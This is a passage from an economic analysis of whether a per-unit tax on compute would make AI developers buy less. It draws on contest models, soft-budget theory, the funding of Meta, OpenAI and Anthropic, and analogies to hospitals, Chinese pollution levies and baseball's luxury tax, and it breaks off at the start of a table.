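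When a developer buys one more unit, its expected winnings rise by V times its rivals' compute, divided by the square of everyone's compute. If there are n equal rivals and each has x units, the others together have (n − 1)x and the total is nx. The gain from one more unit is then (n − 1)V/(n²x). Each developer buys until that gain equals the full cost, so:

x = (n − 1)V/(n²(p + t))

If four developers compete for a prize worth $1,600 and compute costs $20 a unit, each buys 15 units. A tax of $10 a unit reduces that to 10, cutting total compute by a third. Each developer still spends $300, including the tax, and still has a one-in-four chance of winning, because all four cut back equally.

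If the prize doubles in value, each developer buys 30 units before the tax and 20 after. Purchases still fall by a third, but the fall in units doubles to 10. In this contest, a stronger desire for prestige therefore makes the response to the price larger in units.

But using less compute may not reduce the danger. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers also need compute to make their systems safe, and they use less for that purpose when the price rises. When the rivals are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. In the square-root illustration, this means that a one per cent gain in performance must reduce safety by more than one per cent.

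### First at any cost

The objection does hold for a developer that must be first whatever the price. Suppose its leaders believe that 40 units will put it ahead, that 39 will not, and that second place is worthless. With $1,000 to spend and a price of $20 per unit, it buys 40 units and has $200 left. It can pay a tax of up to $5 per unit out of that $200 and still buy all 40, so the tax raises money but prevents no harm. With a $10 tax, it can afford at most 33.3 units. A developer with $2,000 could absorb a tax of up to $30 per unit without buying less.

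The leaders' target of 40 units depends on what their rivals do. If a tax leads the rivals to buy less, even this developer can stay ahead with fewer units. The tax fails completely only if the closest rival is equally determined or does not have to pay it.

A winner-take-all race is not enough to produce this behaviour. In the standard model of such a race, where the largest buyer is certain to win, equal rivals compete until none of them expects to gain. Four rivals for a prize worth $1,600 spend an average of $400 each. Raising the price from $20 to $30 a unit therefore cuts their average purchase from 20 units to 13.3, the same one-third cut as in the gentler contest. A developer is insensitive to the tax only if the prize is worth more to it than any sum of money it could have.

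Few people at frontier developers talk quite like that. Zuckerberg was prepared to waste a couple of hundred billion dollars, which is an extraordinary sum but a finite one. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh recount that he answered "I think so", and that Amodei said he would prefer it as well. A leader who wanted to be first whatever the consequences would have no reason to want a pause. These were answers to a hypothetical question, though, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

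Rational firms can keep racing because each suspects that its rival is not rational. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms push a technology forward while the risk of a disaster that would ruin both of them grows. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. In one version, each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or a "crazy type" that will never stop, and it learns that the rival has stopped only after a delay. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium. If trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to the end. A tax does not remove this doubt directly. It might help a little if firms could see each other's purchases, since a rival that buys less when the price rises is evidently responding to costs.

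### The fear of a worse winner

A developer that expects somebody to build very powerful AI anyway may also fear that somebody worse will win if it holds back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expresses that fear about nations when he writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against Racing to AGI* quotes this passage to dispute it.

In the contest, this belief makes winning more valuable to the developer, because winning also stops a rival from winning. The developer therefore buys more, but it still responds to price. Suppose one developer values winning at $3,200 because it dreads a rival winning, while each of its three rivals values winning at $1,600. At $20 a unit, it buys about 39 units and each rival buys about ten. If all four pay the $10 tax, each cuts its purchases by a third.

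If the fearful developer alone pays the tax, it still cuts back by about a third, to 25.6 units. But each rival raises its purchase to 12.8, so total compute falls by only 7 per cent. As the taxed developer feared, its chance of winning drops, from 57 to 40 per cent. Such a developer has good reason to oppose a tax that its rivals escape, but may not object to one that everybody pays. Gan finds a similar effect without a tax, where restraint by one laboratory reduces the danger much less than a common rule does because the others slow down only partly.

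The belief can also keep developers in a race that they wish had never started. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that beyond a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. That makes sense if each firm expects a rival to get there anyway. Making the race less profitable may not persuade such firms to leave it. A tax could still slow them down by reducing what their money buys, since in this model firms with fewer resources always take longer to build the technology. But the delay does not always make the outcome safer. The firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and on one side of the critical number, having fewer resources raises the risk that the technology proves catastrophic once somebody builds it.

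## What happens when investors or a parent company cover the bill?

A developer with a fixed budget buys less compute when a tax raises the price, whatever its leaders believe. But it need not buy less if someone gives it more money to pay the tax. Several frontier developers could probably get that money from a parent company that profits from advertising or cloud services, or from investors who have covered their losses before.

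### Firms that expect a rescue

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied this problem in socialist economies, where a state factory that spent more than it earned could usually count on the state to cover the difference. Kornai (1986) calls this a soft budget constraint. The help may come as subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The more likely a firm thinks help is, the softer its budget, even before any money changes hands. An unexpected rescue doesn't soften the budget, because it comes too late to influence what the firm bought.

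Kornai argued that soft budgets weaken the response to prices. If the state will cover the loss, a factory manager has little reason to use less steel when its price rises. Prell (1996), in *The 2 Kornai Effects*, distinguishes this from Kornai's better-known claim that firms with soft budgets buy more inputs in the first place.

Huge funding rounds for AI developers are evidence of higher demand for compute, but little evidence of how developers would respond to a tax. In the earlier fixed-budget example, a developer with $1,000 buys 50 units of compute at $20 each, or 33.3 after a tax of $10 per unit. If its investors had given it $2,000 from the start, it would buy 100 units before the tax and 66.7 after. The larger budget doubles the cut in units, but the cut is still a third of its purchases. Investors weaken this developer's response only if they add money because of the tax.

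A soft budget raises a firm's demand for inputs only under some conditions. *The Kornai effect and soft budget constraints* (1995) works these out, first for a known subsidy rate and then for a random one.

Budgets can also be soft to different degrees. *Soft Budget Constraint and Productivity of Chinese State Enterprises* (Tong, 2002) used a survey that asked managers how much help they got from their superiors when they had trouble repaying loans. About a third called the help important, a third said it helped somewhat, and a third reported little or none.

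### The refill share

The refill share, s, is the part of a tax bill that backers replace with new money. A developer that buys x units owes tx in tax, and its backers send it stx. If it spends its original budget B and everything its backers send, then (p + t)x = B + stx, which gives:

x = B/(p + (1 − s)t)

With a budget of $1,000, a price of $20 per unit and a tax of $10 per unit, the developer buys 33.3 units if its backers cover none of the tax and 40 if they cover half. If they cover all of it, the developer buys 50 units, as it did before the tax, and the government collects $500, all of it from the backers.

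For a developer that spends whatever it has, a fixed gift of $200 has the same effect as a refill share of one half, since $1,200 also buys 40 units at $30. But for a developer that weighs value against price, a promise to pay half of every tax bill lowers the tax on its next unit from $10 to $5. A gift of $200 doesn't change that tax, so the developer has as much reason to cut back as it had without the gift.

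Developers order compute before they know what their backers will do, so they can also guess wrong. A developer that expects a full refill orders 50 units and owes $1,500. If the backers refuse, it is $500 short and has to cancel orders or find the money elsewhere.

### Investors who are betting on a prize

A government may keep a failing factory open even when its prospects are poor. Tong points out that Chinese state firms provided housing, schooling and medical care, so closing one would have been extremely harsh on its workers. Investors in AI developers, by contrast, want a return, which limits how much tax they will cover.

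Suppose $150 billion of compute buys a 20 per cent chance of a business worth $1.5 trillion. That chance is worth $300 billion on average, twice what it costs, so investors who care only about the average would cover any tax below 100 per cent of the price of compute. If a developer's chance is only 11 per cent, it is worth $165 billion, and a 10 per cent tax uses up the entire expected gain, so weaker contenders would lose their funding first.

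The same thing happens in the running example if investors expect an average return of $1,600 from 50 units of compute and nothing from a smaller purchase. They will pay up to $32 a unit, including tax.

| Tax per unit | Units if backers replace none | Units if backers replace half | Units if backers replace all | Units if investors expect $1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
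| $5 | 40 | 44.4 | 50 | 50 |
| $10 | 33.3 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| $15 | 28.6 | 36.4 | 50 | 0 |
| $20 | 25 | 33.3 | 50 | 0 |

A government that tried a $10 tax and saw no response could not tell whether the backers would pay any amount or were about to stop paying.

The sudden drop to zero depends on assuming that investors must buy all the compute or none. Suppose instead that the first $75 billion of compute brings a 12 per cent chance of the $1.5 trillion business and the second $75 billion adds 8 percentage points. The second half is then worth $120 billion on average, so a tax above 60 per cent makes it unprofitable. The first half is worth $180 billion on average and remains profitable until the tax reaches 140 per cent. Between those two rates, the developer buys half as much compute, even though its investors are still betting on the same $1.5 trillion business.

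When a weaker contender drops out, total compute may fall by less than the amount that contender was buying. The survivors' chances improve, so their investors will tolerate a higher tax, and others can still use the loser's data centres. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, has already agreed to supply compute to a competitor, Anthropic, under a deal that IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) values at up to $120.5 billion.

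### Investors who plan to sell

Early investors can also make money from a company that never recovers its losses. In *Venture Predation*, Wansley and Weinstein (2023) describe start-ups that sell below cost to drive out rivals while venture capitalists cover the losses. In the traditional account of predatory pricing, the company must later raise its prices enough to recover what it lost. Wansley and Weinstein argue that early backers can profit even if this never happens, as long as they persuade later investors that it might and sell them their shares at a high price. Venture funds are also relatively insensitive to the risk of loss, because they rely on one or two enormous successes to make up for the rest of the portfolio.

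Their leading example is Uber, which raised about $24 billion from private investors and used it to subsidise fares and drivers' pay. It lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it listed its shares, and it did not make a profit until the second quarter of 2023. If a city had charged Uber a dollar a ride in those years, the same investors could have covered that too. It is impossible to know from the losses they accepted how large a charge they would have been willing to cover.

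An investor who plans to sell cares more about the price later buyers will pay than about the eventual prize. Such an investor may keep covering a tax for as long as it expects those buyers to overlook the tax. But it can also stop paying quickly if buyers lose confidence, even when the developer's technical prospects have not changed.

AI developers fit this pattern only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to cut prices on some models, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian summary of agency reports. But a price cut need not be predatory if the cost of running the models is also falling. Anthropic's sales also nearly covered its operating costs in 2026, which Uber's did not do before its listing.

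### Parents with profits elsewhere

Google and Meta run AI laboratories but earn their money from other products. In July 2026, shareholders in both companies showed some impatience. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure from $190 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and its shares fell 7.1 per cent the next day. About a week later, Meta's shares fell nearly 8 per cent after it announced a weak sales forecast and almost $700 billion in future spending commitments.

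Other heavy spenders did better that month. Microsoft confirmed its spending forecast, reported its fastest cloud growth in four years, and gained $450 billion in market value in a day, the largest such rise for any company according to NDTV Profit. Amazon raised its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion, and investors approved because its cloud revenue was accelerating. The Wells Fargo analyst Ken Gawrelski said that a year or so earlier the market had cared about how much companies could spend, but that it was now focused on the return. A compute tax would lower the return on each unit of compute, making spending harder to defend to shareholders who already doubt that it will pay off.

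In October, after the fall in its shares, Meta raised the bottom of its range for 2026 capital expenditure from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the top at $145 billion. This time the shares rose. The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) reported a gain of more than 3 per cent in after-hours trading, and Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) reported 5 per cent. Meta had beaten analysts' forecasts, and more than ten million people had used its new AI agent, Muse, in six weeks.

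Chief executives may have guessed correctly that their shareholders would come to accept the spending. By early November, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were on course to spend more than $720 billion between them in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024 (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Data-centre companies had indicated in July that they might slow down if necessary, but that total shows no sign of a general cutback.

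Meta could easily pay a moderate tax this year. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter capital expenditure of $34.9 billion, nearly double that of a year earlier, as Gerut (2026) notes in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. If all of that spending were taxable, a 10 per cent tax would cost about $3.5 billion. Meta made an operating profit of $22.9 billion that quarter before a large legal charge, and it held $82.5 billion in cash and securities.

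But Meta no longer pays for its expansion entirely from its earnings. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter. The tax would have made that minus $5.6 billion. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale. Meta also plans a new class of non-voting shares, so that it can raise money while Mark Zuckerberg keeps control. Buyers could not vote against a spending plan, but they could offer less for the shares. If the price fell by 8 per cent, Meta would have to issue almost 9 per cent more shares to raise the same sum, which would dilute Zuckerberg's stake.

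Meta appears to be economising elsewhere. It had 15 per cent fewer employees in September 2026 than a year earlier, and it expects smaller losses in 2026 at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division. Whatever the reasons, these reductions suggest that Meta limits its spending but gives data centres priority.

A tax can still change how much compute an AI developer buys when it has a rich parent company. The refill formula describes a laboratory that spends whatever it receives. Alphabet and Meta, however, decide how much compute to buy and also pay the tax, which leaves them less money for dividends, acquisitions or data centres. If they compare the value of more compute with its full cost, they will buy less when the cost rises, however much cash they have. Their wealth removes only the part of the response that comes from running short of money.

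### OpenAI's investors

OpenAI depends on outside money more than the other leading developers do. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) reports that the company may use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, compared with the $25 billion it first expected and the $8 billion it used in 2025. Hardware costs rose sharply over the same period. The cash estimate rose even though OpenAI now expects revenue of $35 billion for the year, 16 per cent more than it had forecast. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times estimate of a $13.5 billion quarterly operating loss.

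The $20 billion overrun resembles an unexpected tax bill. If OpenAI's investors covered every extra dollar of cost, they should have been willing to put in more. Instead, OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and by early December it had raised only about $15 billion. People close to the talks told the Financial Times that OpenAI had pressed existing investors hard to increase their stakes.

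Existing investors often have more reason than newcomers to pay. Someone who already holds $50 billion of a developer's shares might sensibly invest another $5 billion at a poor price if a failed funding round would reduce the value of those shares by more than that. This can soften a developer's budget, as state rescues did in Kornai's work. It works less well with each round because the company keeps asking the same people for more money.

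The valuation OpenAI was seeking fell by $150 billion in the autumn without a tax, and the sum it hoped to raise fell by a third. The overrun was not the only cause, because investors were selling AI shares generally at the time. A tax might lower the valuation by a similar amount. A bill of $10 billion a year for ten years comes to $100 billion, ignoring interest, or 8 per cent of a $1.25 trillion valuation. Investors seem unlikely to cover the full bill in a market like that autumn's.

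For now, OpenAI could pay the tax without new investors, because it had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, when it also expects revenue to triple to $105 billion. But in September, Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* put the company's expected cash use for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. If that total still holds, OpenAI will need roughly $130 billion more than it had in September, even before any tax.

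### Anthropic's customers and contracts

*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion in six months, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge that investors did not have to cover. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that Anthropic had issued notes that investors can exchange for shares. When the company's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. The operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, and in the second quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion.

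Customers have largely taken over from investors in paying for Anthropic's compute. In the first half of 2025, compute and infrastructure cost 201 per cent of revenue, so investors had to cover at least half of that bill. A year later the cost was $8.95 billion, or 55 per cent of revenue. In the third quarter the company had an operating loss of $567 million, but its operations brought in about $2.6 billion more cash than they used.

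A 10 per cent tax on Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 would have cost the company about $0.9 billion and more than doubled its operating loss. It might have recovered part of that by raising its prices, but many of its customers pay by the token and could respond by using less, which would reduce the compute Anthropic needs.

Anthropic's contracts could delay its response to a tax. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic must book much of its capacity years in advance, before it knows how much its customers will use. The New York Times counted agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though some depend on conditions and the final cost may be lower. The Google Cloud agreement runs until 2033 and the Amazon agreement until 2036. A tax that began in 2027 might therefore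 have little effect at first on purchases Anthropic had already committed to, even if its backers covered none of the tax.

Those commitments also make it dangerous to buy too much compute. Spread evenly over ten years, $807 billion is about $81 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of nearly $17 billion is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If its revenue stopped growing, the compute agreements alone could cost $13 billion a year more than customers paid, and a 10 per cent tax would add another $8 billion. A company in this position has good reason to consider a tax before it signs the next contract.

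Anthropic can also ask its new shareholders for money. Reports before the November listing suggested that it might raise as much as $100 billion, but investors' estimates of its value had recently fallen from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. Because estimates can change that quickly, the terms on which shareholders would help pay a tax could depend heavily on when Anthropic asked.

### Suppliers and governments

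A supplier can offset a tax on a developer by charging less for compute. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so they profit in two ways when it grows. In the running example, suppose a cloud company responds to the $10 tax by cutting its price from $20 to $15 per unit, which still covers its $12 cost. The developer then pays $25 per unit, including the tax, and buys 40 units, just as it would if investors reimbursed half the tax.

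The discount costs the supplier $147. With it, the supplier earns $3 on each of 40 units, or $120. Without it, the supplier would earn $8 on each of 33.3 units, or $267. The discount makes sense only if it raises the value of the supplier's stake in the developer, or of its future sales, by at least $147. A supplier with a small stake and plenty of other customers would have little reason to offer it.

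Suppliers and lenders can also let a developer pay later. SpaceX has signed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. Leasing spreads out the cost, including any tax, but Apollo still expects its money back. Kornai would count the lease as a soft budget only if SpaceX expected Apollo to forgive some of the debt or keep lending on easy terms. In late 2026 credit was becoming more expensive, partly because investors were uneasy about how much the AI industry had borrowed.

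Kornai had governments in mind as the backers, and some may be willing to pay for reasons other than profit. MGX, an Abu Dhabi-backed investment company, was one of the expected investors in OpenAI's latest funding round. A foreign state that wanted access to advanced AI might cover an American tax long after an ordinary fund would stop, though MGX's interest in the round does not prove this.

A government can soften its own tax, as Virginia does by returning part of its electricity tax to data-centre operators. But American developers cannot assume that the federal government will always help them. The Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and Anthropic sued.

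### Who comes closest to a full refill

No developer has yet faced a compute tax, so any estimate of the refill share, the portion of the tax that backers would cover, has to rely on how they reacted to other costs. Google's AI laboratory probably offers the closest comparison. Alphabet raised its 2026 spending forecast by about 5 per cent at the midpoint, roughly what a 5 per cent tax on the original plan would have cost. But part of that increase presumably paid for extra capacity, and shareholders who accept spending on more data centres may be less willing to accept a tax that adds no capacity.

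Meta is almost as able to cover a tax. Zuckerberg can overrule shareholders who want to spend less, but he now needs some of them to provide new money. SpaceX raised $86 billion when it listed in June, so it too could cover a tax for a while. But its deal to supply Anthropic with computing power suggests that it will use that power for whatever earns the most.

Anthropic probably has the lowest refill share of the group, since it already pays for compute mostly out of sales and would have to persuade its new shareholders that a larger bill was worth paying. OpenAI's refill share will probably fall over time. Its cash could cover a moderate tax for a year or two, so its purchases in 2027 might hardly fall. By 2029 it would need new investors to cover the tax as well as the losses they already hesitate to fund, and its purchases would probably fall much more.

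## How have charges worked on organisations not run for profit?

No frontier developer has paid a compute tax, but governments and sports leagues have long used charges and payments to change what hospitals, factories and teams do. Many of these organisations do not put profit first. The most useful cases help separate the effect of an organisation's motive from the effect of its budget. For example, a private charity hospital and a government hospital may both put patients before profit, but only the government hospital can rely on the treasury to cover its losses. If the charity hospital responds to a price much as a business does and the government hospital does not, the difference is more likely to come from their budgets than their motives.

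### Hospitals in California

Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, compared how for-profit, private nonprofit and government hospitals responded when California began giving extra money to hospitals that treated many poor patients in the early 1990s. The federal government paid out several billion dollars in the first few years. All three kinds of hospital faced the incentive at the same time, and none of them had caused it, so any difference in their responses probably came from the hospitals themselves.

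The private nonprofits responded as strongly as the for-profit hospitals, and both competed for the poor patients whom the new payments had made profitable. The government hospitals responded much less. Duggan attributes the difference to their soft budgets, a term that normally means somebody covers an organisation's losses. In this case, when a government hospital earned more, the local government that owned it cut its subsidy, so the hospital gained little by attracting patients.

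If a hospital's owner takes back $90 of every $100 that a new patient brings in, the hospital has a financial incentive of only $10 to admit the patient. Similarly, a developer would respond less to a tax if its backers promised to pay most of each bill.

Unlike a tax, a payment makes the recipient richer. Glaeser argues that rich nonprofits can indulge their leaders' preferences, which suggests that the new money should have left the private nonprofits freer to ignore the incentive. They followed it anyway. This is stronger evidence that they would respond to a tax, because a tax would leave them less free to ignore it.

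The study is weaker evidence about motive. Duggan also concludes that the people who ran the private nonprofits were no more altruistic than those who ran the for-profit hospitals, and that the extra spending did not improve the health of the poor. He may therefore have compared two groups with similar aims but different legal forms. If so, his result shows that legal form is a poor guide to how an organisation responds to money. OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Anthropic's public benefit corporation status are legal forms too, and neither is a good reason to expect the company to ignore a tax. A founder's conviction would be a better reason, but the hospital data cannot show how an organisation led by such a founder would respond.

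The payments also rewarded hospitals for treating poor patients, which charitable hospitals were supposed to want to do, whereas a compute tax would penalise what a developer wants most. A nonprofit that really put the poor first should already have been treating as many of them as it could afford. That hospitals accepted so many more once these patients brought in money suggests fairly ordinary motives.

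### Chinese factories that paid to pollute

China's pollution levy, introduced in the early 1980s, offers a test of whether a soft budget always ruins a price incentive, because it applied to state factories. The levy applied mainly to pollution above national standards, and for water it rose with the size of the excess. *Financial incentives and endogenous enforcement in China's pollution levy system* (Wang and Wheeler, 2005) studied the levy with 1993 data on about 3,000 large polluters, about 93 per cent of them state-owned.

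When the levy per unit of pollution was 1 per cent higher, water pollution was an estimated 1.08 per cent lower and air pollution 0.65 per cent lower. For sulphur dioxide alone, the estimated reduction was 1.03 per cent. The water polluters mostly changed how they made their products so that they created less waste, and there was no clear sign that they cleaned up more of it afterwards.

Wang and Wheeler argue that a manager should compare the levy on the next tonne of pollution with the cost of avoiding that tonne. A factory can therefore pay the levy on most of its pollution and still have good reason to cut the rest, like the developer that pays a compute tax on five units and gives up the sixth and seventh. Wang and Wheeler were replying to other researchers, who had argued that the levy could not matter much because it was small compared with a factory's production costs and applied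 only to excess pollution.

Until 1995 a Chinese factory could recover up to 80 per cent of what it had paid under the levy, but only to cover the cost of reducing its pollution. This refund probably strengthened the incentive to cut pollution, which may help to explain why state factories responded so well. Virginia's refund to data-centre operators does not have to be spent on reducing pollution. Investors who cover a developer's tax bill so that it can keep buying compute would weaken its incentive to buy less.

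The size of the estimates is uncertain. Wang and Wheeler calculate each plant's levy rate by dividing what it paid by how much it polluted. If a plant's recorded pollution is too high, its calculated levy rate is too low, so errors alone can make low rates appear to go with heavy pollution. To avoid this, they use only the differences in levy rates that they can predict from other facts, such as local incomes and air quality. The method works if those facts affect pollution only through the levy or through other factors in the model. That is hard to establish, since a rich city with dirty air might also put pressure on its factories in other ways.

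Wang and Wheeler also do not estimate separate responses for state and private plants. State plants did not pollute significantly more than private plants of similar size in the same industry and with the same levy rate. But only about 7 per cent of the plants were private, perhaps 90 of the 1,237 in the analysis of water levies, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. The study does show that a group made up mostly of state factories responded to the levy. Wang and Wheeler think state managers had reason to respond unless they could "run deficits with complete impunity", and that few were likely to have that much freedom.

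### Energy prices and the size of the gap

Tang (2015), in *Energy Prices and Investment in Energy Efficiency*, compares the two kinds of owner more directly. The data cover about 35,000 large and medium-sized Chinese firms from 1997 to 2004. Half were state-owned, 38 per cent were owned by other domestic investors and 12 per cent were funded from abroad. The outcome is energy intensity, the energy a firm uses per unit of output. Because a firm's own energy price might depend on how much it uses, Tang uses the average price in the firm's industry and province.

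| Owner | Fall in energy intensity after a 10 per cent price rise | Price rise needed for a 10 per cent fall |
|---|---|---|
| State | 4.5 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Other domestic | 4.8 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Foreign-funded | 5.2 per cent | 19 per cent |

The state firms responded less, as Kornai's theory predicts, but not by much. Their response was 94 per cent of the other domestic firms' and 87 per cent of the foreign-funded firms'. If soft budgets were the only difference between the groups, private firms had no backers, and each manager responded only to the part of a price rise that the firm itself had to bear, then backers would be replacing between 6 and 13 per cent of the extra cost (the refill share).

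Even that may be too high, because Tang offers another explanation for part of the gap. State firms may have had more equipment whose energy use was fixed once installed. Over several years, they responded to higher prices by investing in more efficient equipment, and the gap between the three groups narrowed. A data centre full of chips has some of the same rigidity, so a weak early response to a compute tax would not prove that backers were paying it.

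Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, can hide part of a soft budget's effect. If energy prices rise, a private firm may use energy more efficiently and also produce less, while a state firm that expects help with its losses may become more efficient but produce as much as before. Energy intensity could fall equally at both firms, although the private firm would use less energy in total. In Tang's model of the whole economy, a 10 per cent price rise reduces energy use by 4.2 per cent, and about a quarter of that reduction comes from lower output. Missing the change in output could matter a great deal when judging a tax meant to restrain the training of very large models, because a developer might use its chips more efficiently and use the saving to train a larger model.

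### Bargaining before the bill arrives

A third Chinese study seems to contradict the other two. *New evidence on the soft budget constraint* (Maurel and Pernet, 2020) examines measures in China's 2006 five-year plan, which set stricter targets for cutting sulphur dioxide in some provinces than in others. Cities with a heavy presence of state firms did not substantially reduce their emissions in response. In the remaining cities, the average target lowered emissions by about 4.9 per cent.

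Maurel and Pernet take this as a sign that state firms still had soft budgets. Poverty does not seem to explain the difference, since median income per head was higher in cities that state firms dominated. The result also held when they changed the state's share required for a city to count as dominated. But they compare cities, so they cannot observe directly whether the state firms in a city were the ones that failed to cut.

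The more important difference is that their study concerns targets, while Wang and Wheeler measure the levy that a factory actually paid. Factories usually negotiate with officials over how much a rule will cost them. Suppose the official levy rises by 10 per cent, and a private factory pays all of the increase while a state factory persuades local officials to limit it to 2 per cent. If both respond to what they pay at Wang and Wheeler's rate for water pollution, the private factory cuts its pollution by about 10.8 per cent and the state factory by only 2.2 per cent. Measured against the official levy, the state factory would seem much less sensitive to price than the private one, even though both responded at the same rate to what they paid.

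There is some evidence of this kind of bargaining. Local officials could reduce or cancel a factory's levy, and a study in the city of Zhenjiang, cited by Wang and Wheeler, found that private firms had less bargaining power than others. Firms in financial trouble had more and tried harder to use it. In Wang and Wheeler's own data, state plants paid significantly lower levies for air pollution, but not for water pollution. A plant at the 90th percentile paid about 80 times as much per kilogram of water pollution as one at the 10th, although part of that gap reflects differences in how far the plants exceeded the standard.

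A developer losing billions of dollars might be able to bargain in the same way, by warning that the full tax would bankrupt it or let a foreign rival take the lead. If the government gave in, the developer's purchases would hardly change, and people might wrongly blame this on its mission or its investors. China gave its local environmental authorities one reason to resist such appeals by letting them keep at least a fifth of the levies they collected.

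In the United States, officials have been lenient towards public bodies too. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro compared about 4,100 public and private power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 public and private water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Public ownership raised the chance that a plant or hospital was breaking an air-pollution rule by about 9 per cent, relative to the average, and the chance of a high-priority violation by about 20 per cent. Public water utilities committed about 14 per cent more health violations and 29 per cent more testing and reporting violations, again relative to the average.

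Public power plants and hospitals that broke the air rules were also about 20 per cent less likely to receive a fine. Konisky and Teodoro argue that regulators find it hard to punish bodies that the public depends on. A fine on a public utility takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator can hardly close the utility. However, in the same study, the gap in enforcement against water utilities was small enough to be due to chance, and the difference in air violations was no longer statistically significant when the comparison included every kind of facility that reports to the federal government.

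Not all of these public bodies had soft budgets in Kornai's sense. Konisky and Teodoro argue that many broke the rules because their managers struggled to get money. A private company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but the head of a public utility may first have to persuade politicians to raise customers' charges. A tight budget can therefore weaken a rule, because the organisation may be unable to buy the equipment required, but it strengthens a tax on purchases, because the organisation can then afford less.

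For AI, the reluctance to punish is more relevant than the money problems. A government that relied on a developer's models for defence or public services would have reason to punish that developer lightly. It would have fewer chances to do so if chip sellers and cloud companies collected a fixed amount of tax with each sale than if officials decided on penalties case by case. Developers could still lobby for exemptions in the law.

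### Owners who want to win

Some sports team owners are more like a founder who wants to be first than any hospital or factory is. Major League Baseball charges a "luxury tax" on clubs whose payrolls exceed a threshold, to keep rich clubs from dominating the league. This partly resembles a corrective tax, because a club that signs a better pitcher reduces every other club's chance of winning, much as a developer that buys more compute reduces its rivals' chances of outranking it.

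Major League Baseball's luxury tax threshold was $244 million in 2026. According to FanSided's *MLB salary cap*, a club pays 20 per cent of the excess in its first year above the threshold and 30 per cent in its second consecutive year. The basic rate reaches 50 per cent in the third year, and clubs far over the threshold also pay surcharges. Blasting News' *Dodgers, luxury tax da 180 milioni* (2026) reports that a persistent payer such as the Los Angeles Dodgers pays 110 per cent on everything above $304 million.

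The Dodgers have paid the largest recent bills. Sports Illustrated's *MLB Owners Expected to Pursue Historic Change* puts their tax at $169.4 million for 2025 and $272.4 million for 2024 and 2025 combined, and they won the World Series in both years. Eight other clubs exceeded the threshold in 2025, including the New York Mets and Yankees, and the nine clubs' total payments set a record. In August 2026 the Dodgers traded for the pitcher Tarik Skubal, which raised their expected bill for the year to about $180 million, according to FanSided's *Dodgers gigantic $180M luxury tax bill speaks volumes about rest of MLB* (2026). By Blasting News' count, half of the league's thirty clubs had entire payrolls smaller than that bill.

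Skubal had $9.4 million of his salary left for the season. At the top rate of 110 per cent, the tax on it was about $10.3 million, so the Dodgers paid nearly $20 million for about two months of one pitcher. The trade shows only that they valued him enough to pay tax at that rate, and they might have refused at 200 per cent.

Sports economists have a model for owners of this kind. Stefan Késenne studied clubs that try to win as many games as they can within their budget, and Helmut Dietl, Markus Lang and Stephan Werner have studied leagues in which some clubs pursue wins and others profit. A profit-seeking club signs a player only if he brings in at least his salary plus the tax on it. At a tax rate of 110 per cent, each extra dollar of salary has to bring in at least $2.10. A club that cares only about winning keeps signing players until it has spent its budget, however little revenue they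 bring in.

Even so, the tax can reduce a win-seeking club's payroll. Let M be the amount it can spend on salaries and tax together, T the threshold and r the tax rate. A payroll of S above the threshold costs S + r(S − T) in total, and setting that equal to M gives:

S = (M + rT)/(1 + r)

If M is $400 million and T is $244 million, a 50 per cent tax reduces the payroll from $400 million to $348 million. If the owner adds enough money to cover the whole tax, the payroll does not fall.

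| Tax rate | Payroll if the club has $400 million in all | Tax paid | Payroll if the owner covers the tax | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
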